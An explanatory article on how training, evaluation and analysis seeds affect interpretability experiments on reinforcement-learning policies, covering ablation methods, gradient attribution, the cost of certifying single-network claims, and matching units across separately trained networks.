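# Training seeds and noise floors in interpretability experiments on reinforcement-learning policies

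## Policies, seeds and the effect of a single unit

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, now usually a neural network, by trial and error. The network acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot, and receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network's weights so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. The trained network is called a policy, and it maps what an agent observes to a choice of action. Interpretability researchers try to explain how a policy produces its behaviour. In one standard experiment, they disable a small part of the network, called a unit, and measure what changes. A unit can be a neuron, a channel of a convolutional layer, an attention head, or a learned feature (a direction in the network's activations that an analysis tool has identified).

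Training involves many random draws. The same code with different draws produces a network with different weights, in which the unit's effect may be larger, absent or of the opposite sign. A measured effect is therefore primarily a fact about one network. How far it generalizes to other networks depends on which random draws the experimenter varied and which they held fixed.

### How training produces a policy

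RL textbooks describe the setting as a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in some state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with a probability that depends on the old state and the action, and gives the agent a reward. A policy assigns a probability to every action in every state. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, often with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy's weights to increase the expected return.

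*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) used an example small enough to run on a laptop. The agent moves about a 7×7 grid, sees only the 5×5 patch in front of it, and has 32 steps to pick up a red ball. Success at step t earns a reward of 1 − 0.9t/32, so picking up the ball at step 8 earns 0.775, and failure earns 0. Training alternates between rollouts and updates. In a rollout, the agent acts for 16 steps, sampling each action from the current network's probabilities, while the algorithm records observations, actions and rewards. In an update, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that turned out better than expected more probable. The next rollout uses the updated network. A run of 200,000 steps contains 12,500 rollouts.

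Deep Q-learning, which became famous for playing Atari games, estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. It keeps a buffer of past experience, typically the last million transitions, and computes each update from a small random sample of the buffer, called a minibatch.

### Where chance enters

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, listed five sources of randomness common to most deep RL programs: the initial weights, the exploratory actions, the environment, the choice of minibatches, and the graphics processor (GPU), where many operations do not give exactly the same result each time. They wrote a version of deep Q-learning that controlled all five, then reintroduced them one at a time. For each condition, they trained five networks on the Atari game Breakout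 for 20 million steps and scored each over 100 episodes.

| What differed between the five runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Minibatch choice | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |
| Exploration | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Environment | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |

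The order of the rows is unreliable. Five networks give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the environment group played a harder game, in which the previous action repeats with probability 0.25. Scoring each run by its best checkpoint instead of its last also raises the minibatch figure from 7% to 21%, largely because of one exceptional network. The five runs in the GPU row shared initial weights, exploration draws and minibatch draws, and rounding differences alone spread their final scores by an eighth of the mean.

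Small differences between RL training runs grow because a policy generates its own training data. Once two agents choose different actions in the same state, they see different states, learn from them, and behave more differently still. An image classifier's training images, by contrast, don't depend on its weights. Nagarajan and colleagues call this growth the cascading effect. In their GPU group, rounding errors first changed an action after tens of thousands of steps. The runs then drifted apart, and the spread in scores widened as training went on. Neural network training can amplify small differences even without this feedback through the data. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that changing one initial weight by the smallest amount the machine can represent, about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, produces nearly as much variability as all other sources combined.

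A seed does not always determine the trained network. Nagarajan and colleagues ran identical deterministic code on two machines and got different learning curves, whereas Reveron-Fonseca could repeat a run on a single laptop processor and get the same weights bit for bit. "Training seed" therefore also loosely means one independently trained network.

### Training, evaluation and analysis seeds

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed gives the same sequence of draws. Interpretability experiments on policies involve seeds at three separate stages, so a reader who sees only "we used five seeds" cannot tell which stage it refers to.

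The training seed fixes the random draws in one training run. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiments, it set the initial weights, the order of the training maps and the sampling of actions during training. Varying the seed tests whether a finding recurs when someone runs the same recipe again. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained three networks on the game Pong with the same recipe and found 5, 7 and 11 active units in a layer of 64. The setting is unusual because Norton left the convolutional layers at their random starting values, so each seed supplied its own fixed set of visual features. Even so, the result shows how much networks trained with the same recipe can differ internally.

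The evaluation seed fixes the random draws in the test episodes for a network with fixed weights, so varying it shows how precisely the experimenter has measured that network. Reveron-Fonseca saved the final weights of 60 runs, half from networks with memory and half from networks without, and replayed each on the same 64 maps with three new sampling seeds. Across runs, the scores from two replays of identical weights correlated at 0.81 for the networks with memory and 0.70 for those without. Longer interactions probably make scores less repeatable. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) compared language models over ten seeds on a tool-calling benchmark. Single-turn scores were largely stable, while multi-turn scores moved by up to about 3%, because an early deviation alters everything after it.

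The analysis seed fixes random choices in the interpretability method. That method is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions, which researchers then treat as units. Varying the analysis seed tests whether a unit reflects the policy or only one run of the method. Most of the evidence comes from networks other than reinforcement-learning policies. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their starting weights on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, and found that the SAEs shared only 30% of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that do recur carry most of the useful signal.

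The most important question for a per-unit effect is whether removing a feature does the same thing as removing its closest match from another SAE. Li (2026) tested this in vision encoders in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. The two removals had nearly the same effect for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the encoder, layer and SAE size, and for none when the second SAE's directions were random. For policies, *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reports that features had similar activity over time across five SAE seeds in two robot controllers. This is weak evidence of consistency across seeds, because the comparison used the most stable features and a single fixed rollout.

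None of the three can substitute for another. Running a thousand evaluation episodes on one network measures that network very precisely but gives no information about any other network.

### One ablation, step by step

An ablation overwrites a unit's activation while the rest of the network runs as usual. Suppose the experimenter has a trained network, a unit to test and m starting states.

1. Run the intact policy once from each starting state and record the return of each episode.
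2. Go back to the same m starting states and run the policy again, overwriting the unit's activation at every time step. Record the returns.
3. For each starting state, subtract the intact return from the ablated return. Average the m differences.

If a policy's returns from three starting states are 10, 4 and 7 when it is intact and 8, 4 and 3 when the unit is ablated, the differences are −2, 0 and −4. The measured effect is −2. A negative number means the policy did worse without the unit.

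In symbols, let s be the training seed and u the unit. Then

d̂(s,u) = (1/m) Σᵢ [Rᵢ(unit u ablated) − Rᵢ(intact)],

where Rᵢ is the return from starting state i. The hat marks a measurement. Without it, d(s,u) is the true effect of unit u in the network from seed s: the value the average would approach over unlimited episodes. K is the number of training seeds and m the number of episodes per condition. The intact episodes serve for every unit, so testing U units in K networks takes K(U + 1)m episodes. RL textbooks, Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, among them, use s for a state; here it always means a seed.

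Some starting states are easy for any policy and some are hopeless. Subtracting the results of two episodes that share a starting state removes much of that difference. In Reveron-Fonseca's data, the map was the largest single source of variation in success, larger than the training seed. Starting states must also differ between pairs. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that a policy which always takes its best action in a deterministic game will play the same episode every time it starts from the same position, so they prepared 100 distinct starting positions. Pairing helps less once the ablation has changed an action, because the two episodes then diverge.

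Return also combines a unit's immediate effect on the policy's actions with everything that follows from those actions. One wrong move near a cliff edge can reduce return more than a hundred altered moves in an open field. Some researchers therefore hold the states fixed and measure the change in action probabilities, which is a different quantity with different noise.

RL papers also use "ablation" to mean retraining without some part of the method. For instance, Reveron-Fonseca trained and tested networks whose memory was blank at every step. Such a network can learn to work without memory during training, while a network that loses a unit after training can't adjust to the loss.

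### What to put in the unit's place

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with another value. Zero ablation uses zero. Mean ablation uses the unit's average over a reference set of inputs, which for a policy means choosing whose episodes to average over. Resample ablation uses the unit's value on another input.

Zero is the simplest replacement value for a unit's activation and the hardest to justify. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a network component. A unit whose activation is usually near 5 may never have output zero in training, so setting it to zero can disrupt later layers both by removing information and by giving them an unusual input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls the extra damage from the unusual input spoofing. It treats this damage as a distortion of the measurement and limits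 it by choosing the constant that hurts performance least.

The choice of replacement value can determine the result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a test on language models that keeps one circuit, a small set of components, and replaces everything else. The model's prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacement values were zeros and in 3% when they were resampled. Using zeros had also removed the components that worked against the prediction, which made the circuit look better than it was.

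An advantage of resampling is that the experimenter can choose what differs between the two inputs. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an RL policy that looks for cheese in a maze, and identified by eye 11 of the 128 channels in one layer that seemed to track the cheese's location. They overwrote all 11 with values from a second maze. The policy's most probable action at a key junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was elsewhere in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place, which provides a baseline for the 40%. However, the channels all came from one pretrained network.

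### Gradients as a cheap estimate

Exact ablation needs a separate run for every unit. Gradient attribution estimates all the effects at once. Let M(a) be some output of the network, say the log-probability of an action, as a function of the unit's activation a, and let δ be the change that the ablation makes to a. The true effect and its estimate are

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a), and Δ̂ = δ · ∂M/∂a.

The estimate approximates M as linear near a. For zero ablation, δ is −a, so the estimate is −a times the gradient of M at a. *AtP* (2024) reports that computing the estimates for a pair of inputs takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of units.

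The straight-line estimate is inaccurate because it ignores curvature. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error into a dominant part that grows with the square of δ and a smaller remainder, so large replacements are riskier. The error can also be very uneven. In one test on the language model GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traces 80% of it to four components. The problem was more severe in *π*0.5, a robot policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation there between estimated and measured effects (r = 0.089). For one type of altered instruction, the gradient predicted the largest positive effect, but the measured effect was negative.

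Gradients are further limited for policies because an ordinary game or simulator is not differentiable. The gradient stops at the network's output, so it can approximate the change in an action's probability in a given state, but not the change in return over an episode.

### Two experiments from 2020

Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) ran an early ablation study of RL agents in *How Do You Act?*. They trained a network with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units on each of three control tasks, including cart-pole swing-up, in which the agent swings up a pole on a moving cart and keeps it upright. They clamped a window of neighbouring units to zero for a whole episode, slid the window along the layer ten units at a time, and compared each return with the intact agent's. In cart-pole swing-up, zeroing units 100 to 119 of the first layer made the agent fail, as did zeroing units 270 to 289, while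 nearly every other window of that size left the return close to normal. Some larger ablations raised the return, which they explain by saying that certain units compete and that removing one side helps. That may be so, but the comparison seems to rest on very few episodes per condition, and a lucky episode would also raise the return. Meyes and colleagues call the universality of their results strongly limited, since they examined a single agent.

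An attribution study from the same year examined a network trained on CoinRun, a platform game that generates a new level each time. The researchers used gradients to find which features in a hidden layer raised or lowered the network's prediction of success, and identified some that responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws. They then edited the weights to remove the buzzsaw feature, in effect a permanent ablation. Over 10,000 levels, the share lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. When the researchers instead made buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it lost 32.20% of levels, so the feature held only part of the network's information about buzzsaws. With 10,000 levels per condition, chance in the test episodes cannot explain the increase. But this study, too, covered only one network, so it does not show whether a second training run would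 have put buzzsaws into one removable feature.

### What to ask of a per-unit result

An ablation nearly always changes something, so the relevant comparison is with the noise floor, the size of effect that the procedure produces when there is nothing to find. In the maze experiment, the swap altered the action 11% of the time when the cheese had not moved, and this rate serves roughly as the noise floor.

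Whether the effect would recur in another run depends on the between-seed variance, the spread of the true effect d(s,u) across independently trained networks. A result can pass the first test and still not recur. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured a behavioural effect, not a per-unit one, in three RL runs with the same training objective. The effects were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant against that run's own controls.

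A mean over episodes in one network can look identical in print to a mean over several networks. The number of units ablated together also matters. Norton zeroed all the active units of a layer at once, and every Pong network fell to −21, the worst score the game allows. Since the remaining units were almost inactive, the next layer received almost no input. This ablation shows that the layer matters, but it does not measure the effect of any one of the 5, 7 or 11 units in it.

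## Claims about one network and claims about a training recipe

"Removing this channel makes the agent ignore the cheese" can be a claim about one trained policy or about the policies that a training recipe tends to produce. Papers often don't specify which is meant, and the two claims need different evidence.

### Two targets

A network claim has the form "in this network, unit u does X", for instance "in this network, ablating u lowers the return by at least 2". It concerns d(s,u), the unit's true effect, for one fixed training seed s. Its truth doesn't depend on other networks, so no further training seeds are needed to test it. The test does need enough episodes, something to compare the effect with and, if the unit is an SAE feature, several analysis seeds.

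A recipe claim has the form "networks trained this way contain a unit that does X". The recipe is everything the experimenter fixes before drawing a seed: the architecture, the environment, the learning algorithm and its settings, and the length of training. A recipe claim usually implies that a large share of seeds produce a network with such a unit. The unit may be in a different position in each network, so a test also needs a rule for matching units across networks.

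A single network provides very little information about p. Suppose p is exactly one half. A researcher who trains one network and analyses it without error will find the unit half the time. If the researcher concludes from one positive case that most such networks contain the unit, they will make a false claim half the time. To keep that risk to 5%, they can conclude from a positive case only that p is greater than 0.05.

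Finding such a unit in one network proves only that p is not zero, meaning that the recipe can produce one. Several well-known studies of RL policies make claims of this kind, so one network is enough for them.

### The case for studying one network

Anyone who uses a trained system uses one particular network. VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft, has 250 million parameters and was trained on 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then with RL over more than 230,000 hours of game time. Its weights are public, and other researchers have built agents on top of it. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, found that VPT can mistake a villager in brown clothes for a tree trunk. When they held a villager in place under some leaves, the agent punched it to death in roughly 30% of episodes. Everyone who runs those weights runs an agent with this fault, even if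 a second training run would not have produced it. Somebody auditing VPT therefore needs claims about that network rather than an average over other seeds, which would describe the training recipe.

Studying one network can also settle whether something is possible. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so a careless move can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent with no explicit model of the game's rules can learn to plan ahead. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it.

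They then added the probes' vectors to the activations to push the agent towards a longer route than it would normally choose. At the last layer, this worked in 98.8% of cases for the agent's own route and 80.6% for a box's route. Random vectors of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively. The paper's main claim is that such agents "can learn to plan". One agent that plans is enough to establish this, provided the evidence that it plans is sound.

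Studying only one network also allows a deeper analysis. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another Sokoban agent with the same basic design, a recurrent network of three layers that runs three times before each move. They inspected all 96 channels of its hidden state by hand and judged that 59 of them store the future path of the agent or a box. Erasing what those 59 channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, and to a random 37 of the path channels by 41.3%, so the difference is not only due to the number of channels. Few groups could label ten networks by hand this way. Measurement can be just as laborious. Jucys and colleagues zeroed 8,192 attention outputs one at a time in each of 300 frames, which took about 2.5 million ablations for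 a single recorded episode.

Jucys and colleagues also defend single-network work as a source of ideas that others can test on similar agents. The maze policy from the previous section is a good example. Mini and colleagues recorded its activations with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference while the agent was running. At the junction where the path to the cheese branches off, the median probability of taking that path fell from 0.81 to 0.03 over 100 mazes. Mini and colleagues conjectured that similar edits would change the behaviour of quite different models. The maze result did not establish this general claim but gave people a reason to test it, and researchers have since steered language models with such edits.

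### How many networks stand behind the wording

Jucys and colleagues compare themselves to "a behavioral biology lab with a single rat" and ask whether any of their analyses would transfer beyond the one checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) they studied. They also tried STEVE-1, another Minecraft agent, and easily got it to chop up village houses. But STEVE-1 is an extension of VPT, so it is not an independent training run. Their wording does go beyond the evidence when they generalize across episodes. They state that ablating a single attention output affects actions only when the agent is uncertain, but the measurements behind this come from one 15-second recording.

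The error bars in Bush and colleagues' main results cover five probes with different starting weights (analysis seeds), all for a single policy. Their appendices add three more Sokoban agents, two that arrange the same kind of layers differently and one with a more generic design and no memory. Probes and interventions gave signs of planning in all three. Since each agent came from a separate training run, the original result is unlikely to be a pure fluke. However, each architecture appears only once, so the results do not show how often any one recipe leads to planning or test whether a particular unit recurs.

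Taufeeque and colleagues came closest to a claim about the training recipe. They write that their results replicate on four other independently trained networks, though this is true of only some of the results. For these networks, they replaced hand labelling with an automatic rule that accepts a channel if its activity predicts future moves accurately enough. Each of the five networks had between 28 and 38 planning channels under this rule. The weights that extend a path from one square to the next also looked alike across the networks, and most of the networks had the expected pattern of competition between directions.

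This is good evidence that the recipe regularly produces channels that *predict* the path. But the ablations and other interventions come from the original network alone, and prediction is a weaker property than causal effect. Taufeeque and colleagues make the same point about earlier probes, which they say gave weight to channels that were only spuriously correlated with the plan. The automatic rule also agreed only moderately with the hand-made labels, with an F1 score of 73.7% for path channels, where 100% would be perfect agreement. The five networks therefore support a claim about what channels the recipe produces and what they represent, but the evidence about the effect of removing them still comes from one network (K = 1).

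Mini and colleagues took their maze policy from an earlier project, which had trained a range of such networks, and chose one they expected to be interesting. They trained a new network with the same recipe to reproduce the reward curve, but analysed only the original. The singular in their title, "a maze-solving policy network", accurately describes the scope of their analysis.

A later study examined an agent that plays Heist, a game in which it must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order and then a gem. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different levels of activation, and no object had a dedicated channel. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer changed the agent's usual first target from the blue key (93% of trials) to the green one (94%). The researchers suggest that networks trained on several goals may represent goals differently from networks trained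 on a single goal, such as the maze policy with its cheese channels.

That is a claim about training recipes, but it rests on one network per recipe. The two networks also differed in depth (15 convolutional layers in the maze policy, 5 in the Heist agent), training levels, and training seed. Any of these differences could account for the contrast. The researchers trained five SAEs for each layer they tested, which guards against a result peculiar to one SAE, but the result could still be peculiar to the policy they studied.

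### When a mechanism may be an accident of the run

The opposing view is that a researcher who studies only one network can correctly describe a mechanism in it but cannot tell which parts the task required and which came from that training run. RL rewards behaviour and does not directly favour one internal arrangement over another that earns the same return, so initial weights and early experience can determine which one develops.

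Jucys and colleagues raise this objection to their own work. They cite earlier findings that networks trained from different seeds can perform alike in familiar situations and differently in unfamiliar ones, even when the runs differ only in a final stage of fine-tuning. They think it likely that retraining VPT many times could produce agents that respond differently to a villager standing motionless under leaves, which is an unfamiliar situation.

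The argument from deployment is also limited, because developers update deployed systems. If internal mechanisms change unpredictably during training, a manual analysis goes out of date with the next version, and Jucys and colleagues conclude that researchers would need methods they can rerun automatically after every significant change. The Heist study gives some evidence of such change, since the general spatial pattern in its activations persisted across saved checkpoints but the details of individual channels drifted. A per-unit effect is one of those details, so even a claim about one network needs to name the checkpoint.

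Which view is right depends on what the result is for. A company about to release a policy needs to know about that policy, while someone predicting the next one, or advising others on how to train theirs, needs to know about the recipe. Experiments have not yet settled how much networks from one recipe differ internally when their behaviour is the same.

### Same accuracy, different circuits

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, using networks small enough for an exact answer. They trained 30 recurrent networks with the same recipe, each with six hidden units. Each network read six binary digits one by one and reported after each digit whether the number of ones so far was odd or even (the parity). All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

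To find out which units carried the running answer, they swapped activations between two inputs:

1. The network reads three digits, called the base. Separately, it reads three other digits, called the donor.
2. The experimenter overwrites a chosen set of units in the base run with their values from the donor run.
3. The network reads three more digits. The swap succeeds if the output is the parity of the donor's digits together with the new ones.

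There are only 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations of base, donor and continuation, so He and colleagues could compute the success rate of every set of units exactly. They defined the size of a network's circuit as the number of units in the smallest set whose swap succeeds more than 90% of the time. The circuit had two units in 10 networks, three in 19 and four in 1. Evaluation noise did not contribute to these differences, because the success rates were not estimated from a sample.

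A recipe claim can do well or badly on the same 30 networks, depending on how its author words it:

| Claim about networks trained this way | Networks in which it holds |
|---|---|
| Two units are enough | 10 of 30 |
| Three units are enough | 29 of 30 |
| Four units are enough | 30 of 30 |
| Three units are enough and two are not | 19 of 30 |

A researcher who had trained only one of these 30 networks would most likely have found three units, and might have written that the task takes exactly three. That would have been correct for the network they trained, but 11 of the 30 had a different number.

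He and colleagues repeated the experiment on five language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, trained with one recipe and different seeds. The models had to finish sentences such as "John gave a drink to" with the correct one of two names mentioned earlier, and the swapped units were attention heads. At a 90% threshold, all five models needed exactly two of their 144 heads, but at 95% some needed two and others three. Whether the seeds differed therefore depended on the threshold the experimenter chose. OpenAI's original GPT-2 small needed three heads at 90%, but it was trained with a different recipe, so its seed may not explain the difference.

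Circuit size also changed within a run. In one of the five models, the size at the 95% threshold went from two to three and back to two over the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%.

### What it costs to certify a claim about one network

The results so far favour the sceptics, but He and colleagues also show that an experimenter can establish claims about a single network with a known risk of error, and they work out what this requires. In their terms, an experimenter certifies a claim by asserting it under a rule that is wrong with probability at most α, whatever the network is like. After each intervention, the experimenter calculates the likelihood of the results under a broad mix of possible networks and divides it by their likelihood under the best-fitting network in which the claim is false. The experimenter asserts the claim once this ratio reaches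 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% risk.

The number of interventions this takes depends on D*, the average amount of evidence that one intervention provides against the closest network in which the claim is false. If D* is zero, no number of interventions is enough. Otherwise, any rule that is sure to certify the claim eventually needs, on average, at least

N ≥ log(1/α) / D*

interventions. Take the claim that swapping a certain set of units succeeds with a probability above τ, and suppose that the true probability is τ + Δ. For small gaps,

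D* ≈ Δ² / (2τ(1 − τ)),

so the cost grows as the inverse square of the gap: halving Δ makes the claim about four times as expensive. With τ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, a set that really succeeds 95% of the time needs at least 180 interventions. At 92% the minimum is about 1,300, and at 91% about 5,200. At 90.1% it is more than half a million, although the published finding, "two units are enough", would read the same in every case. In the GPT-2 models and one of the recurrent networks, the actual costs followed this law at 3.5 to 19 times the minimum.

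The method also worked on larger models. He and colleagues tested 223 claims that some small set of attention heads is enough for a task, in seven language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters. They certified 220 of the claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. For 89% of these, the number of interventions fell within a range they had registered beforehand. Proving that a set is the smallest possible takes more interventions, because the experimenter has to rule out every smaller set. Checking all pairs of heads took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions per model.

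Researchers usually test each candidate set on a fixed batch of prompts and draw conclusions directly from the estimates. This led to claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000 prompts. The certification rule led to no such errors in 3,600 trials.

Each of these certificates applies to one model. It addresses the concern that a single-network result is only noise, and it gives researchers who study one network a standard to meet. It does not change p, however many interventions the experimenter adds. The 30 parity networks show that p can be well below one even when every network behaves perfectly.

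None of these networks is an RL policy. The parity networks learned from correct answers, and the language-model experiments scored a single response as a success or a failure. RL policies generate their own training data, which could make networks trained with the same recipe differ more, but He and colleagues' experiments cannot show whether it does.

The rule for how many trials are needed to detect a given gap carries over more directly, to any intervention with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the agent finishes its task. However, one episode of VPT takes about 15 minutes of processor time, so even the theoretical minimum of 5,200 trials for a gap of one percentage point would take 1,300 hours. Jucys and colleagues avoided running new episodes by replaying a recorded one and measuring changes in action probabilities. The same frames always gave the same probabilities, so the measurements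 had no sampling noise, but the results hold only for the frames in that recording.

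## Finding the same unit in separately trained networks

Hidden units have no natural order, so matching them across networks by number usually pairs units that have nothing else in common.

### Why the unit number carries no information

If two units in a hidden layer swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order and gets the same sum, so the policy chooses the same actions in every state. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) point out in *Convergent Learning* that every trained network therefore has many exact equivalents. A layer of 64 units can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways.

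Training is equally likely to produce any of these orders because standard initialization draws every unit's starting weights from the same distribution. A useful unit is as likely to end up in position 17 as in position 18. The expected effect at each position is therefore the average effect over the whole layer, and averaging over more seeds only brings each position's mean closer to that average.

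Take two networks with two hidden units each and these ablation effects:

| | Network A | Network B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | −10 | 0 | −5 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | −10 | −5 |

Networks A and B each have one strong unit and one idle unit. Averaging across the networks gives two units of equal, moderate importance, which neither network contains. B may just be A with its units swapped, even though the standard deviation across networks, about 7 for each unit, looks like large variance between seeds.

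The same holds for the channels of a convolutional layer and the attention heads within a layer. The output units of a policy are an exception, because each one belongs to a particular action. Networks fine-tuned from a common checkpoint are another exception, since they start with the same units in the same order.

### Matching units by their activity

The most common remedy pairs units that respond to the same inputs:

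1. Feed both networks the same observations and record every unit's activation.
2. Within a layer, compute the correlation between each unit in network A and each unit in network B.
3. Choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.
4. Drop pairs below a threshold fixed in advance, and count their units as unmatched.
5. Compare the ablation effects of the remaining pairs.

Correlation is useful for matching units because it ignores scale. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output, so the size of an activation doesn't reliably show whether two units match.

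Step 3 is known as the assignment problem, and the Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly. Because the solution maximizes the total correlation, it can leave the most correlated pair unmatched. Suppose unit A1 correlates at 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 correlates at 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.6. If the experimenter simply matches each unit in A to its most correlated unit in B, both A1 and A2 are matched to B1, and the experimenter counts B1's effect twice.

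Li and colleagues compared both rules on four image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. In the first layer, the correlation between a unit and its favourite ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some units had an almost perfect counterpart and others had no close one. Where the two rules disagreed, the one-to-one pairing was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may use six units to do what another does with five. The one-to-one rule would then match five of the six well and pair the sixth with an almost unrelated leftover unit, which is why step 4 is necessary.

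The best of many correlations is also high by chance. Over n independent observations, the correlation between unrelated units has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, and the highest of H such correlations can be expected to reach at most about

√(2 ln H / n).

If a unit in network A is compared with 512 unrelated units in network B over 100 independent observations, the highest correlation will be about 0.35 by chance. Neighbouring frames of an episode are nearly identical, so thousands of frames may provide only as much information as a few hundred independent observations. An experimenter can measure the chance level directly by pairing network A's activations from one episode with network B's from another and repeating the search. Shuffling individual frames would remove the similarity between neighbouring frames and make the chance level look too low.

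Searching over layers as well as units raises the chance level further. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared whole representations and took the best similarity score over all pairs of layers. In one family of language models, this score rose with model size, but after correction for chance it fell with size. When the layers were fixed, the correction did not reverse the trend.

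### How many neurons recur

An early study, *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018), concluded that almost no single neuron, or small set of neurons, learned the same thing in two networks. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, put a number on it. They compared every pair of neurons across five language models trained from different seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. For neuron i, they computed

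score(i) = average over the other models of [best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture of neurons].

A neuron counted as universal if its score exceeded 0.5. In GPT-2 small, 4.16% of neurons met this threshold, compared with about 1.3% in each of GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M. A neuron with a close counterpart in one of the other models usually had one in all of them.

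The percentages depend heavily on the definition. Gurnee and colleagues say no principled threshold exists. Subtracting the mixture term also makes the test strict, because a neuron that correlates at 0.9 with its counterpart fails if some random mixture reaches 0.5. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison for GPT-2 small, judging each pair of models separately. They found that 11.3% of neurons were universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6.

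Zeroing all the universal neurons together also changed the model's predictions much more than zeroing the non-universal ones. The neurons that recur therefore seem to matter more than one would expect from their number, although those in the first layer account for a disproportionate part of the effect. The experiment doesn't show that a neuron and its counterpart have the same effect when each is removed on its own. Their activations are correlated, but their outgoing weights can still differ.

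No comparable count exists for RL policies. If the proportion were similar, most neurons in a policy would have no counterpart in another training run, and an average over matched pairs would describe only the few unusually stable neurons that do.

### Policies that see different states

Language models can all be run on the same text, but policies visit different states, so their own episodes don't provide shared observations for computing correlations. The experimenter has to choose one set of observations and feed it to every network. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), for instance, aligns RL encoders using pairs of observations that show the same state in two versions of an environment.

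Equal numbers of recorded episodes from each policy make a reasonable common set of inputs. Policies with memory need whole episodes in their original order, because their activations depend on earlier inputs. The weakness of this set is that every network processes some states it would never have reached itself. A unit may respond unusually to those states, or two units may match only on them. Computing the correlations separately on each policy's episodes shows which pairs match on all of them.

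Networks trained on different experience can also store features differently, so a unit in one may have no match in another. In *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) built a task in which an agent chooses between two branches, S and E, and must then reproduce the values of two out of three features. The network has only two dimensions for storing the three features, so some have to share. Branch S never presents features 1 and 2 together, so an agent that always chooses S loses nothing by storing both along one direction. Branch E never presents features 2 and 3 together, so an agent that always chooses E does best by merging those two.

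Shi and colleagues then trained networks on this task with the RL algorithm PPO, giving some agents an initial preference for S and others an initial preference for E. All 100 agents that began by favouring E ended up choosing it more than half the time, but only 4 of the 100 that began by favouring S did. The two groups also mixed up different pairs of features, as the theory predicts. When the networks had 64 dimensions instead of two, every run ended up favouring E regardless of its initial preference, and there was little interference between features.

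The two groups of two-dimensional networks have no good shared "direction for feature 2", since one group stores that feature with feature 1 and the other stores it with feature 3. A matching algorithm would still return a pair of directions. The experiment shows how experience can change the units themselves, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training seeds have this effect, because Shi and colleagues set the initial preferences on purpose.

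### Matching units by role

An experimenter can also define a unit by what it responds to, such as "the channel that responds to the goal", and look for it in each network:

1. Turn the role into a score, such as how much a channel's activation at a square rises when the goal moves there.
2. Choose a cut-off using one network.
3. Apply the same score and cut-off to every other network.
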